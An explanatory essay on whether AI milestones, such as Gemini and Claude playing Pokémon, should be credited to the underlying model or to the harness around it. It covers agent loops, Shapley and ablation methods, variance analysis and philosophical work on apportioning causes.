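# Crediting the model or the engineered system when an AI reaches a milestone

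## Models, harnesses and what it means to credit one of them

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces more text. By itself it cannot press a button, open a file or keep a record of what it did an hour ago. To use one for long tasks, people add software that feeds it information, carries out the actions specified in its output, keeps its notes and ends the run. Engineers call that software a harness, or a scaffold. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists the loop, the tools, the management of the model's input and the guardrails as parts of a harness. The underlying model is the trained model inside the harness, as its developer ships it, without any software a user has added. A model and a harness together make an agent.

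Many well-known AI results came from agents, while the announcements mostly named the model. In May 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, finished the Game Boy game Pokémon Blue. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), credits the model with completing the game, as did press coverage such as TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master*. But the report also describes the harness, which the independent developer Joel Zhang had built. The harness turned the screen into text, because the model struggled to read the pixels. It also kept a map and supplied helpers for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. It is accurate to say either that a model beat Pokémon or that a model with a screen reader, a route-finder and a map-keeper did, but the two descriptions could lead readers to quite different conclusions about Gemini.

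### One turn of an agent

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains step by step what the harness does in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's documentation.

The Codex harness first builds the model's input from general instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a note on permissions, the current folder and finally the user's request. People decided nearly all of this before the run began, and the model had no part in it. OpenAI's server determines a few other details, such as the order of the opening items.

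Then the model answers, either with a message for the user or with a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. The model chooses what to do next, but only from the options the harness gives it. In *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a test of the packaged instructions known as skills, for example, the model selects the skill, while the harness determines which folders to search, how to present the descriptions and how many of them fit.

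The answer is still only text, so the harness has to parse it for a valid command and then run that command. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, stress that the harness may reject or repair a proposed action before it is executed. The rules for execution also matter. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in several harnesses and found 34 runs that hung because the last command never returned. All 34 were in PI, a lean harness that sets no time limit on commands by default.

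Next, the harness adds the command's output to the input and calls the model again. A model keeps nothing between calls except what the caller puts back in its input, as *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, points out. Even when a model writes itself a note, the harness has to store the note and include it in a later input.

Finally, either the model or the harness ends the run. In Codex, the model ends its turn by writing to the user without calling another tool. When an answer hits the length limit, the PI harness stops the run, whereas another harness, openJiuwen, keeps the partial reasoning and prompts the model to continue. Li and colleagues counted 100 runs that openJiuwen resumed this way, and 48 of them went on to score above zero. OpenHands, an open-source harness, stops a run after repeated identical failures. On one task, the model Kimi K3 had completed its design when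 it sent the same malformed edit four times, and OpenHands ended the run with no code written. The same design passed in two other harnesses, so the zero score resulted from both Kimi's mistake and OpenHands' stopping rule.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), correctly classes every step around the model as a harness decision, from building the input to stopping. This can suggest that the model contributes little to the result, but records of actual runs don't support that. Li and colleagues examined 192 failures in matched runs and found that the model itself started the response to 180 of them. What usually made the difference was whether the harness had reported the failure in a form the model could use.

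### The kinds of help

A thin harness only passes observations to the model and actions back. A thick one does part of the work. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, the report on a 2025 contest in which AI systems played Pokémon, sort such systems by the game information they receive, their tools, their memory, their feedback and any extra training. For dividing credit it is more useful to sort the help by the job it takes off the model:

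- Perception: Joel Zhang's harness for Gemini used data from the game's memory to put the screen into words.
- Memory: the same harness recorded every explored tile on a map, with a count of visits, according to the description that *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reprints.
- Tools: Codex runs commands on the user's computer at the model's request.
- Planning: the contest organisers' own agent had a central coordinator that held a route plan and called in helper models for battles and puzzles.
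- Task knowledge: one contest entry came with a guidebook that recommended a particular starting Pokémon against the first gym leader.
- Checking: every 25 turns a second copy of Gemini reviewed the first copy's play and pointed out hallucinations.
- Repeated attempts: the winning entry in the contest's speedrunning track tried out scripts that a model had written, and returned the logs of failed ones to the model for revision.

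Readers can learn little from a tool's name, such as "pathfinder", about how much of the model's work it takes over. Gemini's pathfinder was another instance of Gemini, prompted to simulate a path-finding algorithm in its own reasoning, so the model still worked out the route, but in a fresh context. The third-placed team in the speedrunning track instead used A*, a standard search algorithm, which computed the route for the model from a grid of walkable tiles taken from the game's memory.

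The presence of a feature also does not show that it contributed anything. An anonymous experimenter who ran three models on Pokémon Red wrote in *Research Notes* that a scaffold is meant to make up for what the model lacks, such as long-term context. But the scaffold may stay the same when the model changes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit of its input, so the company's engineers added resets that cleared the input. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had this habit, which made the resets in the same harness unnecessary, and it would have been wrong to credit the newer model's results partly to them.

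### Retained reasoning and compaction

Two forms of memory can change a score a great deal, and it isn't obvious whether they belong to the model or the harness. Both exist because a model's context window, the amount of text and images it can take in at one time, is limited.

Many current models write private reasoning before they answer. When the harness calls the model again, it can include that reasoning in the input, which is called retained reasoning. Otherwise, the model receives its earlier moves but not the plans behind them. Bolin explains that Codex retains reasoning in encrypted form. OpenAI sends Codex an encrypted block, Codex returns it with the next request, and OpenAI's server decrypts it. A harness can therefore pass on reasoning that its own developers cannot read.

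The other problem is that a long history eventually fills the window. The harness can then drop the oldest material (rolling truncation) or replace the history with a shorter version (compaction). Codex at first compacted the history by asking the model for a written summary when the user typed a command. It now compacts automatically, through an OpenAI service that returns a shorter list of items. One of these is encrypted and, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding" of the conversation. Outsiders cannot check what that item contains. Compaction, like truncation, loses information, and Anthropic's engineers warn that it is difficult to know in advance which details later steps will need. Their system keeps a full log outside the window so that the harness can retrieve old events.

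OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened when the company turned on both features for a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The benchmark's official harness had discarded the reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. OpenAI sees turning the features on as removing a handicap rather than giving the model help, since it trains its models with these features and uses them in its products. The company has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument is fair. The benchmark's designers chose a plain harness because it exposes a model's weaknesses and puts every model in the same position, which suits someone who wants to compare models. OpenAI's choice is more useful to someone who wants to know how well the product works.

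### Where the model ends

The border between the model and the added software becomes unclear when the company that sells the model also runs software behind the same interface.

A single request to OpenAI may run the model more than once, using software that would be called a harness if the developer had written it. OpenAI's interface offers web search as a ready-made tool. GPT-5.6, a model family that OpenAI released in July 2026, can also write small programs that call tools and pass results between them, and OpenAI runs these programs on its own machines. If the developer turns on another setting, the model can start subagents, which are copies that work in parallel, each with its own context. OpenAI supplies the commands for starting, messaging and interrupting the copies, along with instructions for using those commands, and the developer's application runs none of this software.

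AI companies name results after the options users see in the product. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement, "ultra" is a setting that coordinates four agents by default. Yet the table of model scores gives GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra its own column, next to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol Ultra scores 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and Sol scores 88.8%. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the table lists 90.4% for Sol and 92.2% for Sol Ultra, but the text of the announcement attributes the 92.2% to Sol. Google likewise attributes the scores of Gemini 3 Deep Think to parallel reasoning that explores several hypotheses at once, and one of those scores, 45.1% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, was achieved with code execution. Deep Think is a mode, but it looks like a model to the subscribers who select it from a menu.

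One could count everything on the provider's side as "the model". This rule is easy to apply and may be all that matters to a customer. But under it, harness software would become part of the model once the provider moved it onto its own servers, even though it did the same work.

Training also blurs the line between model and harness. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and recovery into the model itself, where earlier systems left them to the harness. Training can also fit a model to one particular harness. Li and colleagues cite Polar, a system that trains models inside existing harnesses. This training raised the same model's score by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the harness made for that model, and by 22.6 points in Codex. A plausible explanation is that the model could already use Qwen Code well but had to learn to use Codex. If so,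 some of the performance that seems to come from a good harness comes from the model's training with it, and removing the harness tests the model in conditions it wasn't trained for.

Training does not appear to tie models closely to their makers' harnesses. If it did, those harnesses would consistently perform best with their makers' models, and Li and colleagues found that they don't. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, but Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra.

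### Three things that credit can mean

People who argue about such results are often answering different questions. Some want to know which model is better, some want to know what a particular model can do regardless of its rivals, and some care only about what the run achieved in the world.

Finding the better model requires a comparison in which differences between harnesses don't affect the result. *SkillBuffBench* compares models only within the same harness, and harnesses only with the same model. The Pokémon runs don't meet this standard. Karten and colleagues note that the Claude, Gemini and GPT projects used different games and harnesses and counted steps differently. Even a ranking from one shared harness may not hold in others. On Terminal-Bench 4, Li and colleagues found Claude Opus 5 ahead of GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands but behind it in the other three harnesses in which they ran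 both.

Assessing a single model's abilities does not require comparing it with a rival, but the help it receives matters a great deal. Evaluators use the term elicitation for setting a model up so that it shows the ability it has. Karten and colleagues report that leading models with no harness made practically no progress in Pokémon Emerald, while several of them reached and beat the first gym leader inside the organisers' harness. The result without a harness clearly understates the models' ability, but the result with one overstates it if read as general skill at Pokémon, because the harness found paths and kept track of progress. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) sets a sensible standard for crediting any one component, which is to state what the support changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses.

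The achievement in the world is the easiest of the three to establish, because a game is either finished or not, and a program either works or doesn't, as a proof either holds or doesn't. A hospital that wants working software has no reason to care which part of the agent deserves the credit, though it will care what the run cost.

Gemini won the game, so its run stands as an achievement. The run is close to worthless as a comparison with Claude, which played in a different harness. It is evidence that Gemini can pursue goals over hundreds of hours, but hardly any evidence that it can interpret images, because it played about as well when Joel Zhang removed them for part of the game.

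Zhang and colleagues also distinguish three ways people read the same score: as a fact about the model, about progress on the benchmark or about the whole agent. They consider only the last well defined. That seems right for rankings of models, but it is too strict for the abilities of one model, since the test without images established a definite fact about Gemini without a second model or harness.

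## When a joint result can be divided and when it cannot

When an agent scores 90% on a benchmark, the 90 points generally cannot be divided between the model and the harness. The agent would score zero if either were missing, because the harness needs a model to run and the model needs a harness to act, so one could credit all 90 points to either. People can instead try to divide the difference between two scores, such as the gain when a team moves to a better model and a better harness.

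### A worked example

On a hypothetical benchmark, a weak model scores 10% in a thin harness and 40% in a thick one, while a strong model scores 50% and 90%. (Harness gains of this size do occur. Zhang and colleagues cite a gap of 34 points between two harnesses running Claude Sonnet 4.5.) A team that replaces both the weak model and the thin harness gains 80 points.

If the team changes the harness first, the score rises from 10 to 40, and the new model then raises it to 90, so the harness gets 30 points and the model 50. If the team changes the model first, the score rises from 10 to 50, and the new harness then raises it to 90, so each gets 40. The same four scores are consistent with both divisions, and the order in which the engineers happened to work is no reason to prefer one.

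The accounts differ because the thick harness adds 30 points to the weak model and 40 to the strong one. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the gain from the harness depends on which model is inside it. Ten of the 80 points appear only when both changes are made, so crediting them to either one would be arbitrary. If the final score had been 80% instead of 90%, the harness would have added 30 points and the model 40 whichever change came first, and there would have been a single correct division.

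Models and harnesses also interact in real agents. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models. In coding scores collected by Guo and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, while the later Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

### Averaging over both orders

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of cooperation, credits each part with the average of what it adds across every possible order of adding the parts. The harness gets 35 points (the mean of 30 and 40) and the model gets 45 (the mean of 50 and 40). The credits always add up to the whole rise, and the ten disputed points are split equally. This is a fair way to split a bill, but those ten points are still a joint result of the model and the harness.

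*Who's the MVP?* (2025) introduced the method for language-model agents. It replaced an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules with alternatives in every possible combination. Each extra part doubles the number of combinations. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran all 32 combinations of five harness parts with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test scored from 0 to 1, access to tools received a credit of +0.177, while instructions to plan received −0.029, meaning that they made the agent worse on average.

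The averages depend on the starting point. If a missing model or a missing harness counts as zero, the Shapley value splits the full 90 points into 45 for each. It would give the same even split to any model in any harness, so it is useless for dividing the full score.

An even split can also describe very different situations, as these invented scores show:

| Situation | Weak model, thin harness | Weak model, thick harness | Strong model, thin harness | Strong model, thick harness | Shapley credit: harness / model |
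|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 10 | 40 | 50 | 90 | 35 / 45 |
| Either change is enough | 10 | 95 | 95 | 97 | 43.5 / 43.5 |
| Both changes are needed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 97 | 43.5 / 43.5 |

A team that skipped the new harness would lose two points if either change were enough, but 87 if both were needed. Someone who saw only the credits could not tell which situation the team was in.

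A Battleship experiment comes close to the case where either change alone is enough. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, tested agents on a version of the game with unreliable observations. A program that estimated where the ships were and planned its shots and questions won 74.1% of 54 games without calling a language model. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, playing without that program, won 77.8%. The main comparison doesn't include gpt-5-mini and the planner together, but because a win rate can't exceed 100%, the planner could add at most 22 points to gpt-5-mini's result, and gpt-5-mini could add at most 26 to the planner's. The planner is also an exception to the rule that a harness scores nothing without a model.

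Engineers more often use ablation, removing one part of a system to see how much the result falls. In the case where either change is enough, going back to the thin harness lowers the result by only two points, so an ablation would make the thick harness look almost irrelevant, even though adding it to the original system raises the result by 85 points. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) measured parts of a prompt both alone and by removal. The gain from optimising all the parts under a shared budget was far less than the sum of the gains from each part alone.

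Ablation also works only if engineers can remove each part separately. Jung and Son point out that if a single model call tracks the game, plans, and reviews its moves, deleting the planning instruction affects the other two jobs as well. Their agent avoids this because each layer is a separate piece of software.

### Why interaction defeats a unique split

Geneticists had the same dispute over genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), Lewontin compares two ways of building a wall. If two men lay bricks, counting each man's bricks shows how much he contributed. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, nobody can measure how much each contributed to a single event. A model and its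 harness interact like the bricklayer and the man mixing mortar, so nobody can measure each one's share of their joint result.

Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcomes for every combination of genotype and environment. The four scores in the worked example are a small norm of reaction. Lewontin thought such tables were impossible to obtain for complex human traits, since nobody can test the same genotype in several environments. AI evaluators, however, can run one model in as many harnesses as they can afford, and if they have the table, they have little reason to publish only a split between model and harness.

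In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2010) explains why credit can be divided in some sciences and not in others. In physics, it makes sense to ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, because each force has its own law and the accelerations add up. A corn plant's height cannot be divided this way between genes and environment, because neither produces any height without the other. Sober concludes that science has no single way of apportioning causal responsibility.

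Whether a joint result can be divided has to be checked case by case. For the 8B model on HotpotQA, Liu found that adding up the separate effects of five harness parts accounted for about 92% of the variation among their 32 combinations. Dividing the credit part by part is a decent approximation there, but Liu's results for a larger model show that it doesn't carry over. Adding a self-review step to the tools lowered the 8B model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised that of Llama 3.1 70B from 0.369 to 0.441. These scores come from single runs, though ten repeats with the 8B model confirmed the direction of its loss. The average effect over the two models is zero, even though the step changed each model's score by 0.072.

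Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, rejects Sober's conclusion and proposes one definition of causal efficacy for all sciences. A cause's efficacy is the effect with that cause minus the effect with a stated alternative, with the background held suitably constant. Northcott illustrates this with Sober's example in which Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have fired if Holmes hadn't. Holmes's shot made all the difference compared with nobody shooting, but none compared with Watson shooting.

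Northcott's definition works well for agents. When either change is enough on its own, the thick harness adds 85 points for someone who must keep the weak model and two points for someone who already has the strong one. Compared with buying the strong model instead, it adds nothing, because either change alone gives a score of 95. All three figures are correct. The definition is useful because it makes people state what they are comparing, but it still gives no unique way to divide the 87 points between the two changes.

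### Shares of variance

Many researchers study groups of results rather than single ones. They run several models in several harnesses and calculate how much of the variation in scores is associated with the model and how much with the harness, a method called analysis of variance. Lewontin's paper mainly criticized this method. The shares describe the particular sample of models and harnesses, and they can change completely when the sample does.

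In the worked example, the calculation attributes 62% of the variation to the model, 37% to the harness and 1% to their interaction. Replacing the weak model with one nearly as good as the strong model raises the harness's share to 99%, even though the harnesses and the strong model stay the same. The replacement scores 48% in the thin harness and 86% in the thick one.

Published shares differ just as widely. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested agents in eight scientific domains. They attributed 41.4% of the explained variance to the models' reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, and 1.5% to the harness. But they used only three models, ranging from GPT-4o to the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two fairly similar harnesses. Such a sample tends to make the model look decisive. The team concluded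 that better harnesses alone cannot repair the agents' reasoning. Giving agents the early steps of successful runs did little for the harder tasks, which lends this conclusion some support, but two harnesses are too few for such a general claim.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found the opposite order on τ-bench, a test of agents that deal with simulated users. Across three models and four harnesses, the harness accounted for 2.9% of the variance and the model for 0.8%. Most of the rest came from differences between tasks. Each combination of model and harness had only one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so the order could be due to chance. Even with perfect data, the two studies could find different orders, each correct for its own sample. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) tested how much its results depended on the sample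 by leaving out parts of its data and recalculating. The harness's share was among the figures that changed the most.

The split also depends on how the interaction is counted. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, defines the "harness share" as the harness's own effect plus the interaction. When either change alone is enough, the model and the harness each account for about 34% of the variance and the interaction for 31%, so the harness share would be 66%. One could just as well add the interaction to the model's share, which would then be 66%. *MedicalHarness* also reports the interaction separately, so readers can assign it differently.

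Sesardic (2022), in *Heritability and Causality*, is less pessimistic than Lewontin and argues that critics have greatly exaggerated such difficulties in the study of human behaviour. For agents, the variance shares are useful to a company choosing among exactly the models and harnesses in the sample. Anyone who wants to generalise has to decide which sample is the right one, and nobody has settled on a standard population of harnesses. Genetics has no settled standard either. *Diversity and its causes*, which covers Lewontin's work, discusses whether the standard should be an even spread of genotypes and environments, the researcher's own choice or whatever history has produced.

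### Drawing out an ability or supplying it

Even if everyone agreed that a harness had added 30 points, those points would be evidence about the model only if the harness drew out an ability the model already had. A harness can do this by, for instance, keeping the model's notes available to it. But a harness can also supply the ability itself, as the Pokémon team's software did when it computed routes with A* search.

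Zhang, Motaali and colleagues approach this by asking who makes the decisions that a test is meant to measure. Their benchmark, ComtradeBench, imitates a trade-data service that sends duplicates and sometimes fails. The agent has to collect every page of records, retry after faults, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned data. The team describes three levels of harness ownership:

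- L0: the harness handles retries, pages, duplicates and submission. The model only fills in a template, for example with the query to run.
- L1: the harness collects the pages and writes the file. The model decides whether to retry or skip after a fault.
- L2: the model makes all these decisions, and must also write out the cleaned records and submit them itself.

The L0 score almost entirely measured the harness. On the published leaderboard, which used L0, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8. In a later test on the task with duplicates, seven models submitted identical data at L0. At L2, four of them still submitted perfect records, but GPT-4o averaged 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero.

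The L2 score doesn't measure the model's true ability, though. In the L1 tests Llama retrieved about 83% of the records, yet at L2 it submitted an empty file. It scored zero because it failed to write out and hand in the data, so we can infer little from that score about how it handles faults. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues sensibly conclude from the results that a score supports a claim about the model only if the harness leaves every decision the claim concerns to the model. Otherwise the evaluator should hand those decisions back to the model or present the score as the whole system's.

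### Five tests

Most harnesses don't come with labelled levels, so an outsider has to look for other signs. Five questions are useful, and each can mislead.

A part of the system that contains knowledge of the task has probably contributed to the result. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* measured this by giving models prewritten plans for individual customer-service tasks and comparing the results with those for shuffled text of the same length. The real plans raised success by 7.17 percentage points, with a 90% interval from about 1 to 13, so the gain came from their content and not merely from a longer prompt. But a part can also do most of the work without containing any knowledge of the particular task. In ComtradeBench, code that retries failed requests and removes duplicates left the model with almost nothing to do, and the same kind of code would suit many data services.

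One test is whether the part makes decisions, as the retry code does. But some decisions don't matter. At L1, the models never chose to skip in 120 episodes, so letting them make that decision revealed nothing about how they differed. A part that makes no decisions can also change the outcome, for example by reporting an error in a form the model can use.

One test is whether the harness also helps with unseen tasks. If it helps only with the tasks its developers had in front of them, they may have built their own solutions into it. This isn't conclusive, though. The self-review step in Liu's experiment contained no answers to particular questions, yet it raised the 8B model's accuracy on school mathematics from 0.22 to 0.33 and lowered its HotpotQA score, averaged over ten runs, from 0.233 to 0.193. Success on new tasks proves even less, because a harness can still supply part of the work,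 as a calculator supplies the arithmetic for sums nobody has tried before.

One way to judge whether the harness explains a result is to try it with a weak model. If weak and strong models tie, as they did at L0, the harness is the likely explanation, provided the grading is sound. ComtradeBench's original grader gave invented records the same 0.987 as correct ones, and a grader like that can produce ties by itself. The test is less useful when the weak model fails, because the harness may provide help that only a strong model can use. On HotpotQA, someone who tested the self-review step only with the 8B model would have thought it harmful and missed the gain it gave the 70B model.

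If a later model succeeded without the engineered part, that would prove that a model can have the ability on its own, but not that the earlier model had it. The later model may even have learned the ability from the part that its developers then removed, as happened in one of the best-known ablations in AI.

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, combined a neural network with a search that explored possible continuations before each move. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated it with and without the search in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, using the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. The full program reached 5,185. The network alone, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, reached 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the complete earlier system that had beaten the European champion.

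Search added 2,130 Elo points during play, but the other 3,055 can't automatically be credited to the network, partly because Elo has no natural zero but mainly because the network had learned from search. DeepMind trained it to predict the moves that the search selected, which were usually much better than its own first choices. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that the team then recombined the improved network with the search and repeated the cycle. When the researchers switched the search off for the rating, the network kept what it had learned from it. To measure how much of the 3,055 came from search, they would have had to train another network without it.

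## Pokémon runs with maps, tools and hints

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are nearly identical Game Boy games. The player explores towns, forests and caves, catches creatures and trains them to fight, and earns a badge for beating each of eight gym leaders. With all eight badges, the player can cross Victory Road, a cave full of boulder puzzles, and finish the game by defeating the Elite Four and a champion. Children can finish the game, but it takes thousands of decisions, and a model that misreads the screen or loses track of its plan can wander for days.

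David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, began testing Claude models on Pokémon Red in 2024. The Information reported in February 2025 that Claude 3 Sonnet could not get the game going and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did only a little better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made enough progress for Anthropic to promote the game as a benchmark, and Hershey streamed its attempt live as Claude Plays Pokémon. Joel Zhang started a similar stream, Gemini Plays Pokémon, on 28 March 2025.

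### The runs and their outcomes

These are the best-known runs in which the model received more than screenshots. (Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol later finished FireRed, a remake of Red, from screenshots alone.)

| Model | Game | Harness | Reported length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | Hershey's | about 215,000 actions by 19 April 2025 | three badges at best |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | Joel Zhang's, changed during the run | 813 hours | finished on 2 May 2025 |
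| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | Joel Zhang's, fixed | 406.5 hours | finished |
| GPT-5 | Red | a third harness, with a notepad and a minimap the model built | 6,470 steps | finished |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | a later version of Joel Zhang's | 1.88 billion tokens | finished with 16 badges |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | a later version of Hershey's | about 200,000 steps | reached Victory Road |
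| Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | a later version of Hershey's | about 30,000 steps to Victory Road | stuck there for months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Hershey's, with new tools | no comparable count | finished in May 2026 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best result by April 2025 was three badges, according to TechRadar's *I'm a massive Pokémon fan and now I'm obsessed with AI models* (2025). The model lost much of its time in Mt. Moon, a cave near the start. *Research Notes* describes Claude getting lost there, using a Pokémon's digging move to return to the entrance and starting again, which it did more than 100 times.

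Claude Opus 4.5 got much further, but slowly. It reached an office building called Silph Co. after 29,000 steps, then spent just over 50,000 more inside. To open the doors there, it needed a key card that lay on the floor in plain view, but it mistook the card for a person or dismissed it as worthless. A mansion with switch-operated doors took another 112,000 steps. In Victory Road, it could not make out the floor switches that the player has to push boulders onto. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road far sooner, then failed at the same puzzles.

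A stalled run is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Opus 4.5 picked up the key card on a random visit after weeks of searching. If Hershey had stopped the run the day before, people might well have concluded that the model could never get past Silph Co.

### How the Claude and Gemini harnesses differed

By April 2025, Gemini had got nearly twice as far in Pokémon as Claude in about a third of the actions (68,000 against 215,000). Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google's AI Studio, publicised Gemini's progress and noted that the next best model had only three badges, though with a different harness. Julian Bradshaw argued in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) that the difference in harnesses made the comparison meaningless. One reader objected that nobody had called it a rigorous test, which is true, but Kilpatrick's post did present the two badge counts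 together.

Both harnesses gave the model general advice, screenshots with an overlay, data from the game's memory, a way to find routes, summaries of older history and a critic. They differed in how much work each part did.

Claude received its location, the condition of its team and which tiles it could walk on. Gemini also received the positions of objects, and text labels for types of tile, such as water, grass and trees that a Pokémon can cut down. The label for trees may have mattered a great deal. Claude 3.7 could not tell such a tree from an ordinary one, and *Research Notes* attributes the end of Claude's progress to this. It also suggests that Gemini may have been ahead only because it could see the tree. But Joel Zhang's harness for Gemini, at least in its final form, took the label from the game's memory, so Gemini did not need to see the tree.

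Gemini's harness included a text map that marked the doors and ladders to other areas. Claude had no such map. In the FAQ on *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the stream's information page, Joel Zhang defends the map by arguing that humans build mental maps as they play and current models cannot. This is a reasonable argument for including the map when the goal is to win the game, but testing whether a model can keep track of where it has been requires a run without one.

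Bradshaw thought Claude had the better route-finder, because Claude could name any reachable tile on the screen and ordinary software would walk the character there, while Gemini had to work out the route by reasoning. A commenter on Bradshaw's post disagreed, because Claude's tool worked only as far as the edge of the screen, while Gemini's could plan a route halfway across a map if Gemini had already explored the tiles on the way. The commenter's argument is stronger for mazes, where the hard part is choosing a direction when the exit is out of sight. *Gemini 2.5* reports routes of up to 50 actions, and in extreme cases 150. Claude's tool was more reliable over short distances, but Claude hardly ever called it in the simplified version of Hershey's harness used for *Research Notes*.

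For memory, Claude wrote to a knowledge base, a set of files it could consult later. Gemini's harness summarized its history about every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000. Gemini also kept a list of goals and contingency plans.

The critics worked in much the same way in both harnesses. Gemini's critic also wrote a "walkthrough" based on what Gemini had learned in training, and it was often wrong. Joel Zhang had considered supplying a real walkthrough but decided that it would be unfair. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the critic sometimes helped keep the player focused on a false belief, such as the idea that a thirsty guard wanted tea. The guard wants tea only in the later remakes, and Gemini spent many hours looking for tea, which does not exist in Blue.

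Even specialists have described these harnesses inaccurately. Karten and colleagues write that in mid-2025 the Claude, Gemini and GPT streams had no explicit mechanism for evaluating their own decisions, but Bradshaw had described critics in both the Claude and Gemini harnesses that April. Karten and colleagues' table also lists tools that Gemini wrote for itself, which Google's July 2025 report mentions only as a plan for future runs. Dividing credit from a table of features therefore requires checking which version of the harness the run used.

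### Changes during the first Gemini run

Joel Zhang developed the harness in front of an audience while Gemini was playing. When Gemini got lost in a maze in the hideout of Team Rocket, the game's criminal gang, Zhang told it to stay on that floor and solve the maze, but Gemini left anyway. It received the pathfinder on 14 April and used it to solve the maze. In Victory Road, Gemini had solved two of four boulder puzzles by itself and was making slow progress on the others when Zhang added a helper for them. Zhang also made smaller changes, such as adding a line to the prompt that discouraged planning routes across several floors, because such plans had led to hallucinations.

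The best-known intervention concerned the Lift Key, which operates an elevator in the hideout. Because of a bug in Red and Blue, the player has to talk to a particular gang member twice to get the key, and Joel Zhang told Gemini so. When viewers asked whether this was cheating, Zhang replied that it was not, because the project was still in development and the interventions improved Gemini's general reasoning instead of giving it specific hints. In April the FAQ described the Lift Key as the only thing that came "even close" to a specific hint, but by June it called the Lift Key the only exception.

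The hint itself seems minor, since a human player could easily be caught by the same bug. But calling it the only exception is a little generous, given the instruction about the maze. Joel Zhang's better argument is that Hershey had also refined the Claude harness before streaming began. Both developers used what they had learned from watching a model play, but a developer who makes changes during a run can respond to the obstacle currently holding the model up, as Joel Zhang did with the maze and the boulders. Companies that deploy agents do this all the time, so the run realistically showed how people get useful work out of a model, though it did not test what Gemini could do unattended.

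The FAQ for Joel Zhang's Gemini Pokémon stream asks readers not to treat the stream as a benchmark and explains that Gemini and Claude had different tools and received different information. When someone on Reddit asked why Gemini had been so much more successful than Claude, Zhang credited Gemini's better framework.

The second run came much closer to a test. It began on 22 May 2025 with the harness held fixed, and Joel Zhang promised to intervene only if a technical limitation left Gemini completely stuck, and then to restart the run. Gemini finished in exactly half the time of the first run, even though it also went through the Seafoam Islands, an optional dungeon that may be the hardest in the game.

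The halved time cannot be credited to the finished harness alone, because the second run also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A new prompt told the model to play as if it had never seen the game, which seems to have prevented some hallucinations but may have kept it from using helpful knowledge. Luck may also have contributed. In the Safari Zone, where the player has only 500 steps to find two items, Gemini needed 17 attempts in the first run and five in the second.

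The first run shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro could finish Blue with a harness and a developer who kept improving it. In the second run, it finished the game with a fixed harness and without the developer's help. That is an advance, but the harness still contained what Joel Zhang had learned from the first run. For example, its prompt for the boulder helper explained the physics of puzzles that Gemini had already faced in the same game. A game for which nobody had tuned the harness would have been a fairer test.

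### Several models in one harness

*Research Notes*, by an anonymous experimenter, tested Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 in nearly the same harness, based on Hershey's public version. The additions included coordinates printed on the screenshot, red squares over impassable tiles, a record of recently visited tiles, permanent labels the model could place on the map, and a critic.

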